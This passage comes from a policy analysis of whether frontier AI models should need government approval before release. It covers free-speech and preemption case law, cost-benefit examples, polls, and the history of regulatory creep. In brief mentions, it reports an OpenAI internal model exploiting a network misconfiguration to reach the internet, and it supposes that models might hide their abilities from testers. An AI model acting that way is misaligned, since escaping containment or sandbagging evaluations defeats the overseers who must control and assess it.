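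| | New York disclosure statement | Guangzhou model filing | June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Merger notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the activity wait? | Until the company files | Until a number arrives | It had to stop | 30 days, or longer after a second request |
| How much choice do officials have? | They can return an incomplete form | Wide, with unpublished tests | Wide | They can ask for more, then sue |
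| Who must prove the case? | Nobody | The company | Anthropic, in effect | The agency |
| How soon can a court rule? | No special deadline | A company without a formal refusal has little to challenge | No deadline | Before or soon after the wait ends |

Suspension alone is a poor test of whether a requirement is a notice or a permission. Under merger notification, the companies have to wait, but the agency still needs a judge to block the deal. Guangzhou and the letter are permissions on every row of the table. New York's filing suspends deployment but leaves officials almost nothing to decide, so it is a notification.

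### Is releasing a model speech?

The American safeguards apply only if the government is restricting speech. The nearest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a case about encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. US export rules treated strong encryption much like a weapon. Officials told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995.

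In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority treated the code as speech because cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Applying *Freedman*, it held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought national security required it, applications referred to the president had no deadline, and rejected applicants had no meaningful review in court.

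*Bernstein* is of limited use to AI developers. The majority limited its ruling to source code that people use to communicate, and left open the status of compiled object code. The Ninth Circuit also withdrew the opinion within months to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

Other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech, but they have not always protected it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. Model weights look more like that program than like Bernstein's code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. Researchers do study weights,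 though, and a developer who publishes them for research would have a better free-speech argument than one who sells access to a chatbot.

A developer could argue instead that the model's answers are speech. This argument came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida wrote that she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Legion's lawsuit over the June 2026 letter could have produced a ruling, but the company dropped the case first. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion had argued that Anthropic's models or their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers.

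The outcome would probably depend on the grounds on which officials could refuse approval. A US agency that blocked a model for giving working instructions for a biological weapon could argue, as in *Corley*, that it was regulating what the product does, but blocking one for its answers about a politician would be censorship. India's short-lived advisory followed a chatbot's answer about the country's prime minister, and a similar American rule would have had to satisfy at least *Freedman*. Judges have distrusted vague grounds such as "national security" because they could cover both kinds of refusal.

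### When the government makes a company speak

American courts treat a duty to publish test results as a restriction on speech because it forces the company to say something, even though it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the result often depends on which of three standards a court chooses. Under strict scrutiny, the usual standard for a law that dictates what people say, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Under the *Zauderer* test, the most lenient of the three, the government can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if this serves a substantial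 interest and isn't unduly burdensome.

Courts used to review most business disclosures under *Zauderer*. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that more technical subjects are controversial too, and courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk.

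Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 involve laws closer to AI safety reporting. One blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a requirement that online services report the risks their products pose to children and how they would reduce them. The court applied strict scrutiny to that requirement because it made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The reports were confidential, so sending a report to an agency instead of publishing it does not remove the First Amendment problem.

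In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal issued the first ruling on an AI transparency law, refusing xAI's request to suspend California's AB 2013. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data on twelve topics, such as its sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and found nothing in the law meant to influence the models' output. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than the more lenient one, and thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced evidence.

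xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, appealed and asked for strict scrutiny. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, lawyers worry that a broad ruling for the company could also bring down SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois act. California replied that its law covers "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, reported Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

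A ruling on climate reports, issued nine days before that hearing, is the better guide to safety reports. Under one California law, companies with more than $1 billion in revenue must report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. From 2027, they would also have had to report emissions by their suppliers and customers. National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) describes how a divided Ninth Circuit panel let the first requirement stand because it covers facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors. The panel found the supplier and customer requirement probably unconstitutional because it concerns what independent third parties do. It also ruled against a separate law on climate-related financial risk, which required companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgements on a politically contested issue. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit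 Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that both requirements the panel ruled against remain on hold. The ruling is preliminary, and either side could still ask for a rehearing.

On this reasoning, a state could probably require the invented developer to publish that its safeguards failed in 3 of 100 attempts, because that is a fact about its own product that a business customer might want to know. SB 53's duty to summarise an assessment of catastrophic risk is more open to challenge. It requires the company to predict harm that depends on what strangers will do with the model's answers, much as a supplier's emissions depend on the supplier. The state can reasonably reply that SB 53 does not impose an official view of how dangerous AI is, since each company chooses its own criteria and describes its own conclusions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to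 ask for facts rather than judgements and to tie each disclosure to the product, which would favour a law that requires test results over one that requires risk assessments.

An approval requirement can be easier to defend in American courts than a publication requirement. If releasing a model is not speech, requiring a licence to release it raises no prior-restraint problem, but a duty to publish opinions about its dangers still compels speech.

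### What approval does to a victim's lawsuit

Approval can also protect a company from lawsuits by people its product injures. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar US states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has twice decided how this affects injured patients' lawsuits, and the answer depended on how thoroughly the FDA had examined the device.

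Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic had marketed the faulty part under 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims under Florida law go ahead. The FDA had checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one and had set no specific safety requirements for it, so a jury's verdict would not contradict any FDA decision.

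In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's artery. This device had gone through the FDA's full approval process, which took reviewers an average of about 1,200 hours per application, compared with 20 hours for a 510(k). The Court held by eight votes to one that the approval did impose specific requirements, because the manufacturer could not change the approved design in ways that affected safety without applying to the agency again. A jury that found the design negligent would in effect add a state requirement, so the law barred the claims. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's own rules.

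The protection depends on the statute's wording as well as on approval. Congress passed no such general clause for prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue over the drug's warning label, even though the FDA had approved that label.

Suppose the invented developer launches its model, and someone uses one of those dangerous answers in an attack. Under SB 53 the victims can sue for negligence and use the developer's published results as evidence. If Congress instead created a licence with a clause like the one for medical devices, and the agency had approved a 3% failure rate, the victims could not argue that a careful developer would have done better. They would have to show that the developer had broken a condition of its licence, for example by switching off a filter after approval.

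A bill that lets the government test models but not approve them, like Hawley and Blumenthal's, would be closer to *Lohr*, because the testers would set no requirements that a jury could contradict. The effect of bills that override state law without creating a licence is harder to predict. In *Riegel* the Court counted a jury's finding of negligence as a state "requirement", so a clause that overrides state requirements on catastrophic risk could block victims' lawsuits even though no official had judged the model safe.

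## What approval would add and what it would cost

Judges can decide whether an approval requirement is lawful, but lawmakers have to decide whether it is worth having. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. A dangerous model can do harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers in competition with each other will sometimes release a model despite a bad test result.
3. A government that only receives reports cannot prevent this.
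4. A regulator can judge the tests well enough to do better.

The argument needs all four, and critics have attacked each of them.

### Irreversible harm

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed. He thinks biological risks may soon follow the hacking risks that Mythos exposed. A rule that works only after such harms occur comes too late, and the damages could exceed everything the responsible company owns.

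In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Daniel Castro rejects the comparison between AI models and drugs. He describes models as information products, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes fraud and defamation after publication instead of requiring permission beforehand. He also thinks the deeper hacking problem is insecure software, which attackers already exploit without advanced AI, so governments should concentrate on fixing it.

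Fixing software takes time, though, and delaying a release can provide some. The comparison with publishing fits harms that a court can compensate, which probably include most harms from chatbots. The fact that some harms are irreversible therefore supports requiring approval only for a few grave risks, and most strongly for published weights. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against regulating by the worst imaginable case, because officials should consider how people would probably respond to the danger.

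### Releasing despite a bad result

Competition affects what developers promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause on its own, citing less careful rivals. Sam Altman told senators in May 2025 that American models led Chinese ones by "not a huge amount of time", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). In a race that close, each company has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result in its own favor.

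Companies sometimes hold back. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in September after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet. But a company that contains its own model is also protecting itself, whereas a biological attack would mostly harm people outside the company.

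A regulator would probably set a higher bar for release than the company does, so the two would disagree mainly about borderline results, such as the invented developer's 3 failures in 100 attempts. The premise is more convincing for borderline results than for one so alarming that the company's own engineers would refuse to launch. Amodei does not seem to think one company can slow down alone. In September he proposed pacing frontier development through embedded outside evaluators, coordination among the leading companies and international cooperation, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026).

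### What reports cannot do

Officials who only receive reports can ask questions, warn the company and perhaps embarrass it, but most governments can do more. The US Commerce Department had no power to approve AI models in June 2026 and still took two of them off the market, and the European Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act.

The premise therefore supports some power to intervene, and a licence is only one form of it. Unlike a stop order, a licence makes the developer wait for approval and bear the burden of proof. These differences matter a lot when the evidence is thin or the agency is slow, but much less when officials get the results weeks before launch and can act within a day.

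### Judging the tests

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective, a point he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Anthropic accepts in its framework that no mature system of independent evaluators exists yet. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models.

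Private testing firms could fill the gap, but Lorica points to the credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which uses independent standards to test how products fail. Anthropic suggests that officials rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies cannot choose a lenient one.

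A regulator that makes mistakes can still improve on the present arrangement if it stops more of the dangerous models than developers would have stopped themselves, without delaying too many safe ones.

### Why drug approval fits AI badly

Supporters of approval often ask for an "FDA for AI". Carpenter and Ezell examine which conditions allow drug approval to work and whether frontier AI meets them. They take no position on whether approval is a good system for drugs.

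A drug regulator knows roughly what can go wrong. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, so they can define it, measure it and estimate its probability from trials with many patients. For AI, officials may be able to list possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, and they may not be able to complete the list. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws, like those who run bank stress tests, cover only the scenarios they think of. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

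The FDA also knows which tests are happening, because companies must register a drug with the agency before trying it on people, and outside scientists help design and analyse the trials. Insurers help with enforcement by paying only for recognised products. AI has no comparable institutions, and its developers have commercial reasons to reveal little. In finance, where regulators watch companies closely, US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

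Even the FDA struggles to get follow-up studies finished once a drug is on sale. Companies committed to 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later. An AI agency that approved a model on condition of further testing could expect similar trouble.

Finally, the FDA has a manageable number of companies to oversee. An AI regulator might not, because cheaper training could let many small laboratories develop frontier models. Companies that build on someone else's model can also change its risks without having the access or expertise to test it properly.

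Some parts of the drug system fit AI better. Frontier training is still expensive, so there are few developers to supervise, and it uses so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect an unreported training run. Regulators could also collect reports of harm from models already released, as the FDA does for drugs already on sale.

Regulators could also rely on stand-in measures. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on evidence such as tumour growth, which researchers can measure sooner than survival. A dangerous-capability test could similarly inform approval before an attack happens. But its scores would be harder to check, because there is almost no record of AI attacks to compare them with. Doctors can check later whether shrinking tumours meant longer lives, and they still argue about it.

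Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for effective approval might not yet exist, and that governments could create them by learning from lighter rules. They saw the greatest obstacles in enforcing rigorous tests and in the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement has become easier since then, because state laws require developers to publish results, federal testers see some models early, and Anthropic gives researchers from METR employee-like access. Indicators have improved much less, as shown by the three chemists who could not agree on one model's grade. Carpenter and Ezell also recognised a flaw in their own advice, since a government cannot learn gradually from a catastrophe it does not recover from.

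### Delay

Castro notes that US reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while companies develop models in months. The comparison overstates the likely delay for AI, because much of the time in aircraft reviews is spent building and testing hardware. China's large-model filing, the nearest existing equivalent, usually takes two to five months. A delay that long can still hurt a developer if a rival launches in the meantime. It also hurts users, including security teams who would use a better model to repair their software.

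Amodei shares part of this worry. In the same essay where he calls for blocking dangerous models, he asks the FDA to speed up, because he expects AI to produce more and better drugs than the present system can handle. He wants lighter rules for what AI helps to invent than for AI itself. An agency could reduce the delay by testing a model while the developer runs its own tests, as OpenAI let officials do with GPT-5.6. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

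### Foreign and open-weight models

An American agency can refuse to approve an American company's model, but anyone can still download a model published by a foreign developer. Castro compares this to restrictions on encryption, which would burden mainstream American providers without stopping determined criminals from finding the same tools elsewhere. Anthropic's tests in June partly support him, since a model from the Chinese company Moonshot found the same vulnerabilities as Fable.

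Refusing approval is useful only until a comparable model is freely available. That delay may be long enough to repair important software, but vaccines and disease surveillance take longer. Carpenter and Ezell accept that shared international rules would matter more for AI than for drugs, because harm from AI can spread across borders.

Strict rules do not always drive companies to the laxest country, however. European drug regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but over time they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them the stricter of the two. European governments had a reason to catch up because they had their own patients to protect. A government that fears an AI-assisted attack on its own hospitals may have a similar reason to match stricter rules abroad.

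### Capture by large companies

Critics have accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting licences to keep out competitors. In 2023 the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity called Altman's proposal a "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*. David Sacks, then advising the White House, later accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Out of Control's newsletter article *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*

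Applying for approval costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by covering only very large developers, so a start-up would not need to apply. Large companies could still influence the standard, as Baidu and Alibaba did by helping to draft China's, because they have the staff and test data that an agency would want to use.

A company's self-interest does not mean its proposal is wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else write the test and to keep companies from choosing or paying their own testers.

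### Abuse of discretion

Castro argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs permission. He asks readers to imagine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the government had been able to hold up all the company's commercial releases. Officials who control approval can delay a release by leaving the application unanswered, without accusing the company of anything.

In June 2026 a Commerce Department letter showed how much the department could do without a licensing law. *Out of Control* opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the letter was worse, because a few officials acted on concerns they did not explain. It predicts that companies will slow their releases for fear of similar orders, and it calls on Congress to require clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control.

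A licensing law could provide these safeguards, and might leave officials with less discretion than they have now. Anthropic wants the law to require the same standards for all models of equivalent capability, and to forbid officials from favouring or punishing a developer on grounds unrelated to its evaluations. But no set of safeguards changes the fact that a hostile official has to justify a stop order, whereas a company that needs a licence with no deadline has to justify its launch to that official. This drawback of approval depends less than the others on the state of the science and more on who is in office.

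### Twenty releases, one of them dangerous

A made-up example shows how the premises and the costs interact. Suppose developers want to release 20 models, one of which is dangerous, and tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

If an agency refuses every model that the tests flag, it stops the one dangerous model 80% of the time and holds up 10% of the 19 safe models, or 1.9 on average. If developers only report the results and heed half the warnings, they stop the dangerous model 40% of the time and delay 0.95 safe models on average. Approval therefore stops an average of 0.4 more dangerous models and delays 0.95 more safe ones, or about 2.4 safe models delayed for each extra dangerous one stopped.

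The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Extra dangerous models stopped by approval, per 20 releases | Safe models delayed for each of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Developers heed 90% of warnings | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| Tests catch only 50% of dangerous models | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Tests wrongly flag 20% of safe models | 0.4 | 4.8 |
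| One model in 100 is dangerous | 0.08 | 12.4 |
| One model in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.008 | 125 |

The share of models that are dangerous matters most because it affects both the benefit and the cost of approval. If delaying a safe model for 30 days costs $1 million a day, approval is worthwhile in the original example if a dangerous release would do more than about $71 million of damage on average. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about $3.7 billion. Nobody knows the share, but it has probably risen as models have improved, which is roughly Amodei's reason for wanting approval now and not in 2023.

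The more often developers heed warnings, the less approval adds. But the number of safe models delayed for each dangerous one stopped stays the same as long as developers heed true and false warnings equally often. They may heed true warnings more often, since they know their own models well. If they heed three-quarters of the true warnings and a quarter of the false ones, approval stops only 0.2 more dangerous models than notification does, and delays about 7 safe ones for each.

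The agency's competence matters as well. In the original example, developers who only have to report their tests stop 40% of dangerous models. An agency with a veto would do no better if its tests caught only 40%. That could happen if the agency hired badly or if models learned to hide their abilities from its testers.

The example also leaves out review time. If all 20 models had to wait 30 days for a decision, the delay alone would cost their developers $600 million, or $1.5 billion for each extra dangerous model stopped. Lawmakers can avoid much of this cost by setting a short deadline, letting the review overlap with the developer's own tests, and requiring approval only for models whose early results look worrying.

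### Who has changed position

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). The agency he proposed could also revoke licences. Microsoft also supported licensing, and Carpenter and Ezell list a 2023 paper by the company among the proposals for it.

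Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that pre-approval would slow innovation. The question was leading, and it wrongly implied that the EU requires approval for general-purpose models. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval.

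Altman based the rest of his answer on the need for data, infrastructure and products that people want, and did not discuss dangerous test results. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that experience had made him "more afraid that it could go too far". The newsletter post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* suggests, less flatteringly, that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The Senate's mood had certainly changed, from restraining AI to building it faster than China.

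By June 2026 OpenAI accepted much more government testing than Altman had in 2025, but it still opposed the licence he asked for in 2023. Altman asked Congress to pay for more government testing, with specialists in hacking and biological weapons, and to reject any requirement for official sign-off, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. In its blueprint that month, OpenAI accepted compulsory review without a government veto. In September Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed Astra before its release. He said the process was voluntary, but "we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

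Anthropic moved the other way. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. Amodei thinks Mythos supplied that evidence. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient".

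Amodei now wants the government to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail high safety standards, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic would again be accused of wanting to lock in its own dominance. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated by October, with its test of imminent disaster, was much narrower than Amodei's essay.

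The White House's position shifted within weeks. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of its National Economic Council, said it was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, as medicines are. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then stressed that the administration wanted innovation, not bureaucracy, and the June order made testing voluntary.

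### What the polls asked

Americans support almost every AI safety measure pollsters ask about, but the pollsters rarely separate notification from approval. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies disclose their safety-test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. These would be very different laws, so the identical figures suggest that many people were endorsing safety in general.

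The same survey found 80% in favour of federal authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk". That wording implies the finding is correct, so it leaves out safe models that a regulator would delay by mistake. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the company, while 35% were unsure. Respondents were also suspicious of the companies' own proposals for regulation, which 43% thought mainly served the companies and 9% thought mainly protected the public.

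The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Of these, 65% preferred a rule that companies "would be required to submit" their most advanced models for government safety review before release, and 22% preferred voluntary review. Having to submit a model for review is different from needing approval to release it, and the question did not mention what would happen after a bad review. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording.

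Support fell to 59%, with 23% opposed, when the institute asked about government testing and mentioned critics' fears of government influence and slower development. In another pair of questions, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful systems depended on the alternative. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred compulsory safety measures to the ban by 66% to 21%.

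In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In the same poll, 47% wanted to slow the development of powerful AI so that people could assess its safety, 30% wanted to pause it, 14% wanted to keep the present pace and 5% wanted to speed it up. But 69% also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China.

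In a University of Maryland survey, 79% favoured requiring AI programs to "pass a government test before they can be put into use". This is the closest survey question to one about a licence, but it concerned decision-making programs that might be biased or insecure, rather than frontier models that might help someone build a weapon.

People can support rules without trusting those who would apply them. In a February 2026 poll by FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about the everyday use of AI, and the same share were at least somewhat concerned about the government regulating it. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, but that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

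## Whether reporting duties grow into approval duties

Someone who wants the government to see safety-test results but not to control releases may still oppose a reporting law, fearing that it will grow into an approval law. AI companies used this argument against California's SB 53. Shortly before the final vote, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that they saw the bill as the first step down a slippery slope. Fourteen months later, the state government proposed compulsory safety standards and a power to shut models down.

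### How one law can lead to another

According to the creep argument, a reporting law makes an approval system easier to add because it creates an agency, settles which models the rules cover and collects test data, all of which an approval system needs. An official who has read about a bad result will be blamed if people die, so she will want the power to stop a release. After a crisis, legislators give her that power, and they seldom take it back.

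The law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that one decision can make another more likely even when the two are logically separate. One of his main examples is gun registration, which makes confiscation much cheaper because the government already knows who owns each gun.

Suppose an AI reporting system costs $100 million, and an approval system costs $150 million because it needs the same reporting plus people to make decisions. A legislator values the reports at $60 million and a veto at a further $80 million. She votes against both laws, because the first would cost $100 million for $60 million of benefit and the second $150 million for $140 million. If her colleagues pass the reporting law anyway, adding the veto costs only another $50 million, so she votes for it even though she values the reports and the veto the same as before.

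Someone who favors reporting but opposes approval has to weigh the value of a reporting law against the risk that it makes an approval law more likely. If they value the reporting law at $20 million after costs and think an approval law would do $50 million of net harm, they should support reporting unless it raises the chance of approval by more than 40 percentage points. Anyone making the creep argument therefore has to explain how reporting could lead to approval and also estimate how much more likely it makes it.

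Volokh describes other mechanisms besides costs. People may take a law's existence as a sign that its purpose is sound, and a mild law that companies evade may persuade voters to accept a harsher one. Two months after Newsom signed SB 53, the advocacy group ARI objected to a similar weakness in it. A company could comply, ARI wrote in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), while stating in its framework that it did essentially nothing about the risks. ARI wanted any federal law to go further.

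Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described the "regulatory ratchet" in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of how American inspectors enforce rules in fields such as factory safety and food. A scandal creates demand for stricter rules, and few politicians gain by proposing to relax them later. Officials also have more to lose from wrongly allowing a product than from wrongly delaying one, because the victims of a harmful product can appear on the news, while people who would have benefited from a delayed one usually don't know they missed out.

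Rules can also grow without any new vote. *Avoiding Regulatory Creep* (2004), by the British government's Better Regulation Task Force, blamed this on unclear aims, guidance that businesses treat as binding, and inspectors who ask for more than the law requires. China's filing system for chatbots grew in roughly this way. In the United States, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in June 2026 that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become standards of care, which courts use to decide whether a company was negligent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks a court might eventually hold a new laboratory to the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September, even if the laboratory never signed it.

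### Medicines: from silence to a decision

Until 1938, American companies could sell most new medicines without telling the government. Congress changed this after a manufacturer dissolved an infection drug in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Companies then had to apply to the FDA with evidence of safety, and an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency acted. The agency could extend the period to 180 days.

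In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many other countries already prescribed, often for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. She found the safety evidence weak, and shortly before the 60-day review period ended she told the company that its application was incomplete. When the company sent more data, a new 60 days began, and she did the same again. In early 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

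That November, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, including 17 the FDA counted in the United States.

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market under a rule that treated the FDA's silence as consent. She succeeded because she noticed the problem in time and because the word "incomplete" could be read broadly. Many of the American cases happened because the law also let companies hand out experimental drugs for testing without notifying the FDA. Richardson-Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, so officials had to find out who still had the pills.

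Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, at first mainly over prices, and his bill was struggling when newspapers told Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a version of it in October. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, and they had to prove that it worked as well as that it was safe. Thalidomide did not clearly show the need for either change, since the old rules had kept it off the market and its problem was that it was unsafe. New rules also made companies notify the FDA before human trials, so in that part of the system the duty to notify came after the duty to get approval.

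Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in his history *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA reviewers had already built much of the 1962 system in practice over the previous two decades. This supports the part of the creep argument about agencies, because the FDA did accumulate staff and habits. But the bill had stalled in Congress until the thalidomide disaster won it the votes to pass.

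### Chemicals and food

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before producing a new chemical. If the agency did nothing, the company could start production. According to the US Government Accountability Office, companies had reported about 32,000 new chemicals by 2005, and the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of them. Only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data.

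In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding about each new chemical before production begins, so manufacturers can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't responded. The change took 40 years, and no single disaster prompted it. The agency had lost an important court case in 1991, Europe had adopted stricter rules, and several states were writing their own. Manufacturers also supported the reform, partly because they preferred one federal system to many state ones. The change led to long delays. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA had completed fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days since 2017.

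Food factory registration is a clearer case of a reporting duty growing into something like an approval duty. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made food factories register with the FDA so that officials could trace contaminated food. Factories mainly had to give names and addresses, much as AI developers do in New York's disclosure statement, and the FDA could not remove a factory from the list for being dirty. In 2011, after several outbreaks of food poisoning, Congress let the agency suspend a factory's registration when its food could cause serious harm. A factory may not sell food without a registration, so officials could now stop its sales by suspending what had begun as a simple filing. The FDA first used this power the following year, against a peanut-butter maker in New Mexico.

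New York's legislature could make the same change to its AI law by adding one sentence. The law already bans deploying a model without a current statement, and lacks only the power to suspend the statement.

### Encryption and personal data

American encryption rules moved in the opposite direction, from approval to reporting. In the 1990s, programmers such as Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish strong encryption code online. From January 2000, people publishing source code that anyone could download only had to email the government a copy or its web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the email requirement for most such code.

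The United States loosened its export rules on encryption because software companies were losing foreign sales, courts were questioning the rules, and strong encryption was available abroad. Neither a reporting duty nor a crisis drove the change. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages, but he dropped the idea within weeks. By then, banks and online shops depended on encryption.

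Data protection law in some European countries also began by requiring permission. Sweden's 1973 law required a permit for each computerised register of personal data, and a later reform limited permits to the more sensitive registers. The EU's 1995 directive then made most organisations notify a national authority before processing personal data by computer. Authorities received huge numbers of notices and could do little with them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, abolished the general duty to notify because it had created burdens without always protecting people better. The European Commission had estimated that this would save businesses €130 million a year.

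The GDPR is stricter in other ways, however. Organisations must keep their own records, report serious data breaches within 72 hours and assess risky projects in advance. If a high risk remains, they must consult the authority, which has up to eight weeks to respond, or 14 in complex cases, and can prohibit the processing. Fines also rose sharply. Because the GDPR ended notices about ordinary processing but strengthened officials' powers over dangerous processing, both sides of the debate over whether reporting duties grow into approval duties can cite it.

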